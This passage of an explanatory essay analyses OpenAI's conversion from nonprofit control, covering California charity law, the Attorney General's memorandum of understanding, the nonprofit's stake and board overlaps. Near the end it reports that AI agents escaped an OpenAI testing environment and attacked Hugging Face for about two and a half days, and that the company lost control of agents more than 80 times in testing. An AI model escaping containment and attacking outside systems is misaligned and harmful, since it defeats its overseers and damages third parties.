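The other explanation is a rumour that Altman had called Papan shortly before the change. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had signed a petition supporting the bill, repeated the rumour in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit* without naming a source. He also told KQED that he suspected lobbying. OpenAI had hired lobbyists to oppose AI bills in Sacramento, but that does not show that they or Altman persuaded Papan to drop this one.

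### Could money replace control?

The health-care model works best when money can buy much of what the charity provided. A nonprofit health insurer helps people get medical care. If it becomes a for-profit company, a foundation funded by the proceeds can pay for clinics, research or treatment for people without insurance. Some of the original service may disappear, but the public still gets something close to it.

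OpenAI's nonprofit has a different stated purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it pursued that purpose partly by controlling a company that was trying to build AGI. A foundation with $30 billion could pay for safety research, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the California Court of Appeal refused to let a nonprofit corporation that had run a hospital for many years use its assets for medical clinics. According to the San Francisco Foundation's petition, the court had to decide whether the new use fitted the corporation's own purposes, regardless of whether clinics were desirable. A charity's assets are tied to its particular purpose and cannot be moved to a different one just because it is also worthwhile.

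In 2020, OpenAI's nonprofit removed a commitment to open-source technology from its statement of purpose, and the petitioners used this case to challenge the removal. This was not their strongest use of the case, because the original commitment applied only "when applicable" and the petitioners accepted that there were serious arguments against releasing AI openly.

The case is more damaging to the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would pay for work in fields such as health care, education and science. If running clinics was too far from the purpose of running a hospital, school grants are surely too far from the purpose of developing AGI safely. The same rule would also have limited the petitioners, because any independent foundation that received OpenAI's assets would have had to spend them on safe and beneficial AI, even if California's communities badly needed money for other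 things.

Chan Loui and Horwitz reached a similar view by setting out the steps a court would follow. The court would first ask whether the existing purpose had become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. Only if it had could the court approve a new purpose, which would have to be as close as possible to the old one. They thought OpenAI would probably fail at the first step. Its purpose was plainly lawful and possible, and OpenAI could hardly argue that it had so much money that the purpose had become wasteful, because it said it needed more. They also doubted that a court would find the purpose impracticable because investors disliked nonprofit constraints.

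They wrote that the nonprofit could give up its position as parent company if it received fair market value, including payment for lost control. More than half of its board would need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, and its new work should include monitoring AI companies and reporting on them. This was close to the health-care model, with a foundation that would monitor the industry as well as make grants.

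The signatories of Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) thought even this was too little. They included former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. In April 2025 they wrote to the Attorneys General of California and Delaware to oppose any transfer of control over AGI from the charity to a for-profit company. The AI newsletter Obsolete noted in *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* that the San Francisco Foundation's coalition, by contrast, wanted adequate compensation for the nonprofit.

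Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) later listed what the nonprofit stood to lose under the December 2024 plan, none of which a payment to a foundation would replace. Under the old structure, the company had to put its charitable mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. OpenAI had also promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it.

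This argument fits OpenAI's stated purpose better than the health-care model does. Its weakness is that the nonprofit's control had already failed an important test in November 2023, when the board had full legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. Anyone who thinks the board will never be able to resist investors and employees has good reason to prefer an independent foundation with a lot of money. But the nonprofit could not easily buy its powers back, so people who think a better board could use them will want to keep them.

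### OpenAI's case for restructuring

OpenAI's lawyers argued in their reply to the petition on 15 May 2025 that the company needed to restructure to pursue its mission. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Donations could not cover the cost of computing on that scale. By 2025 Meta was planning to spend up to $65 billion in a year on capital for AI, Google had committed $75 billion, and Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion.

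The lawyers said OpenAI's unusual structure put it at a disadvantage because it could not offer investors or employees ordinary shares. Many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds, and those who invested had made their money conditional on changes to the structure. If OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission might control AGI.

This is a good argument for letting OpenAI raise outside capital, but it does not show that the nonprofit had to give up control. OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control, and still expected the new structure to attract investors. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* pointed out that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since a round can attract more money than it needs while some investors stay away. But the shortage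 of capital may have been less severe than the letter implied.

Chan Loui and Horwitz objected, more basically, that the nonprofit's purpose is to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI. OpenAI could point to its charter, which says it must be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective. But the charter also promises that OpenAI will stop competing and help another project in some circumstances, so its drafters clearly expected that OpenAI might sometimes serve its mission by letting someone else finish first.

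The health-care model is also limited because it would have restricted OpenAI but not its largest competitors. Charitable trust law binds OpenAI because its founders chose to create a charity and dedicate its property to a public purpose. Google, Meta and xAI did not start as charities, so neither AB 501 nor a consent rule for nonprofits could have applied to them.

OpenAI's lawyers also answered the charge that the plan would end nonprofit control. They called this a misconception, although it had accurately described the plan when the petitioners wrote. Under the revised plan, they said, the nonprofit alone would appoint the directors of the new PBC and could remove them at any time. The nonprofit would also have to agree to any sale of the company or change to its mission. The lawyers compared this with Mozilla, a nonprofit foundation that controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

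Critics replied that these powers were weaker than those the nonprofit already had. The existing company had to put its mission first, but a PBC's directors would only have to balance the mission against other interests. The nonprofit could not change that legal duty by replacing a director.

Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain told Obsolete that the plan would also move responsibility for enforcing the mission from the Attorneys General to "self interested shareholders". Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to sue over a PBC's failure to strike that balance, and Obsolete reported that legal scholars could not find any case of a court holding a PBC liable for such a failure. SoftBank had invested $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. It was not worried by the revised plan, and its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed"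 from SoftBank's perspective.

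## How did OpenAI's actual review compare with a consent proceeding?

Bonta obtained conditions on control, safety and future changes even though he had no power to refuse OpenAI's plan. A consent proceeding would have added a deadline, a public meeting and a public file. The public file would have mattered most, because outsiders still cannot tell whether the nonprofit received full value.

### From inquiry to agreement

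California Attorney General Bonta's inquiry began before OpenAI announced its December 2024 plan. When it ended, his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described a year-and-a-half investigation, which puts the start at about April 2024. In January 2025, The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that Bonta had asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

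On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI referred to detailed discussions with his office. Those discussions probably influenced the decision, but OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign, so it is uncertain how much Bonta contributed.

Bonta's office then negotiated over the revised plan. OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. The memorandum of understanding (MOU) followed on 27 October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day.

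Jennings ran a parallel review in Delaware. According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, she considered whether the deal treated the nonprofit fairly and left it in control of the new PBC. She worked closely with Bonta's staff and secured similar commitments.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The MOU's full title includes the words "Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection". In it, the California Attorney General agreed not to object as long as OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, nothing material changed, and the nonprofit's board approved the deal.

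**Control.** The MOU confirms the nonprofit's powers over the PBC's directors, mission and asset sales, which OpenAI had described in May. The nonprofit holds these powers through a special class of shares, and in most cases any new shares that carry a vote on directors also need its approval. The nonprofit's board can give up the special shares, in which case the nonprofit would lose these powers.

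Not for Private Gain found a further limit in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. However, the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

**Safety.** On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on these issues. It can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and can attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be a PBC director.

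**Directors.** A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides who meets this test. Within a year of the restructuring, one nonprofit director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

**Future changes.** The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it agrees to:

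- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors or materially weaken its special shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The Attorney General can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense. The notice does not come with a power to refuse.

**Monitoring and remedies.** The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute under the MOU. The MOU has no schedule of penalties, but the Attorney General reserved all his other rights. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

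### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the PBC's common equity, valued at about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that gives it the right to more shares if the PBC's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has described the extra shares as significant but has not disclosed the number.

In January 2025 the press had reported a stake of about $30 billion, which Not for Private Gain put at roughly 9% to 19% of the company. The final stake was also worth more than the $97.4 billion Musk's group had offered. But the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps, and the value of that right depended on how likely OpenAI was to become enormously profitable.

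Suppose OpenAI has only two possible outcomes. In the ordinary one, it produces $1 trillion for its owners and no investor reaches a cap. In the extreme one, it produces $10 trillion and the caps limit investors to $1 trillion. The nonprofit's old direct stake was reportedly about 2%.

| Outcome | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Nonprofit's share under the new terms, without the warrant |
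|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| Extreme: $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these figures, the old terms are worth more on average if the extreme outcome is more than about 3.6% likely. The warrant would raise that threshold, but nobody outside the deal can calculate by how much. Not for Private Gain declined to judge the price because OpenAI had disclosed neither the full terms of the warrant nor the details of the caps.

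### Point by point

| | Consent law | OpenAI's review |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act first | The nonprofit, which needs consent before it signs | Bonta, who had to sue if he wanted to stop the deal |
| Deadline | 90 days from notice, with one possible extension of 45 days | None; the MOU came 17 days after the first formal notice |
| Public meeting | At least one before any decision | None required |
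| Public file | The notice and supporting papers | No required file; Bonta released the MOU, but important documents stayed private |
| Factors | Ten listed, plus anything else relevant | No list; general charity law |
| Fair value | The Attorney General weighs whether the price is fair market value | Bonta relied on OpenAI's statement that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit |
| Paid experts | The nonprofit pays | The nonprofit pays for reviews of future changes |
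| Monitoring | Experts, at the expense of the party that must comply | Annual public reports and regular meetings |
| Court remedies | A court can order compliance, and the Attorney General can recover legal fees | A named court, with no special provision for fees |

On fair value, the MOU contains no valuation and no finding by Bonta on price. He may still have tested OpenAI's figures thoroughly, since his advisers received documents from the company.

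### Would the December 2024 plan have needed consent?

If section 5914 had covered AI developers, the December 2024 plan would almost certainly have needed consent, because it moved control of the business to the PBC.

The trigger for disposing of assets probably applied too, because the section covers exchanges as well as sales, and the nonprofit would have exchanged valuable rights for shares in a for-profit company. OpenAI could have argued that it was only reorganising a subsidiary that already held the staff and technology. But the nonprofit had moved the technology to the for-profit arm in 2019, and that transfer would probably have needed consent at the time.

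Even the final deal would probably have needed consent. The nonprofit kept the power to choose directors, but it exchanged its profit rights for shares and lost its direct management control over the old company.

### Which differences might have changed the outcome?

A public file and an independent appraisal are the parts of a consent proceeding most likely to have made a difference. If an appraiser had found that the profit rights were worth more than the 26% stake and the warrant, Bonta would have had a specific figure to bargain with and would have found it harder to accept less. The appraiser might instead have found the price generous. A public meeting would have helped if OpenAI had released the draft terms beforehand, because critics could have challenged the overlapping boards before Bonta signed.

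The power to refuse consent might also have won Bonta more concessions. He could have insisted that the PBC put the mission first in every decision, not only those on safety and security, without having to persuade a judge that anything less was unlawful. It is impossible to know how far he would have pushed.

The 90-day deadline would have forced OpenAI to file earlier. If the 90 days had started on 10 October, Bonta could have taken until 8 January 2026, after the year-end deadline for OpenAI's funding round. To be sure of a decision by 31 December, OpenAI would have had to file by 2 October, or by mid-August if Bonta extended the review. This time pressure would have given Bonta bargaining power, but he already had much of it from the threat of a lawsuit.

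The rules on experts, monitoring and enforcement probably would have made little difference. The MOU provides fairly close substitutes going forward, and Bonta investigated for 18 months without a statute that made OpenAI pay for his experts.

### Did Bonta get enough?

Bonta's office said the concessions would keep the charitable assets in use "for their intended purpose", prioritize safety and keep OpenAI in California. The commitment to stay in California helps the state's economy but does little for a charity whose purpose is to benefit all of humanity.

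In November 2025, Not for Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but maintained that the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's mission. Under the earlier plan, the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's powers, and the Attorneys General would have lost nearly all oversight of the business. The final deal let the nonprofit keep some further powers and the Attorneys General keep some oversight. It also committed the PBC to OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing in some circumstances. Not for Private Gain doubted that this promise was legally binding because it is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

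The nonprofit lost a great deal compared with the old structure, including its right to govern AGI. Not for Private Gain also warned that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution, because the nonprofit receives more shares if the company grows tenfold.

The overlapping boards are a more immediate weakness. When the deal closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The nonprofit can dismiss the PBC's directors, but its board would mostly be deciding whether to remove its own members. The MOU requires annual training for people who serve on both boards, which may help them understand their separate duties but does not remove the conflict.

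Not for Private Gain said the Attorneys General might exercise more oversight in practice than before, even though they now had power over less of the business. They had always been able to investigate, but now they had specific promises to check and regular meetings where they could ask about them.

### What has happened since

OpenAI met the deadline for another nonprofit-only director by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the MOU's first year, accepted that this met the minimum requirement, but counted only two of 11 directors who were not on both boards. The MOU's wording makes even the minimum uncertain. It called for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant serving in October 2025, appointing a newcomer was not enough, and an existing director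 should have left the PBC's board.

Some of the report card's other criticism goes beyond the text of the MOU. The MOU has no clause requiring the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly, although the report card says it does. Not for Private Gain had recommended such a requirement.

Critics have also questioned OpenAI's business with companies in which its leaders have a stake. According to the report card, about two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Russell reported in the *Sacramento Bee* that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups, asked Bonta to investigate. The MOU requires robust conflict-of-interest policies, but its 21-day notice requirement does not cover a purchase like this.

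The same coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI's planned IPO, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group. It also wanted him to examine whether the Foundation's governance and compliance with the MOU protected enough against conflicts. An appraisal at this stage could show whether the nonprofit had received too little, but the price would be harder to correct once new investors had bought shares.

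**The Hugging Face lawsuit.** In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped an OpenAI testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Bonta opened an investigation, issued a subpoena in September, and sued both the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

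In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleged that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

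OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta's lawsuit accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Stanciuc (2026), *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. He asked for court orders to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. These claims do not rest on the MOU or on charity law, so the state could bring them against an AI company that had never been a charity.

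Bonta had practical reasons to choose these laws. The MOU gives the safety committee authority to require precautions, but using that authority poorly is not clearly a breach. OpenAI's closest promise is to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which is too vague to enforce easily. A claim that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duties would have required evidence of what they knew and decided. The Unfair Competition Law also has fixed penalties, which the MOU does not, although any penalty the Foundation pays could come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

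The suit also casts doubt on how much the MOU's monitoring achieves. OpenAI had promised Bonta regular meetings and timely information about its operations, but he alleged that it answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted documents.

**Ballot proposals.** The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, backed a California ballot initiative and then an amended version, numbered 25-0032A1. The amended version would give agreements like the MOU statutory force, which could make enforcement much easier. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so if breaking the MOU also broke a statute, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for each violation as well as an order to comply. Neither version was in force when Bonta sued in November 2026.
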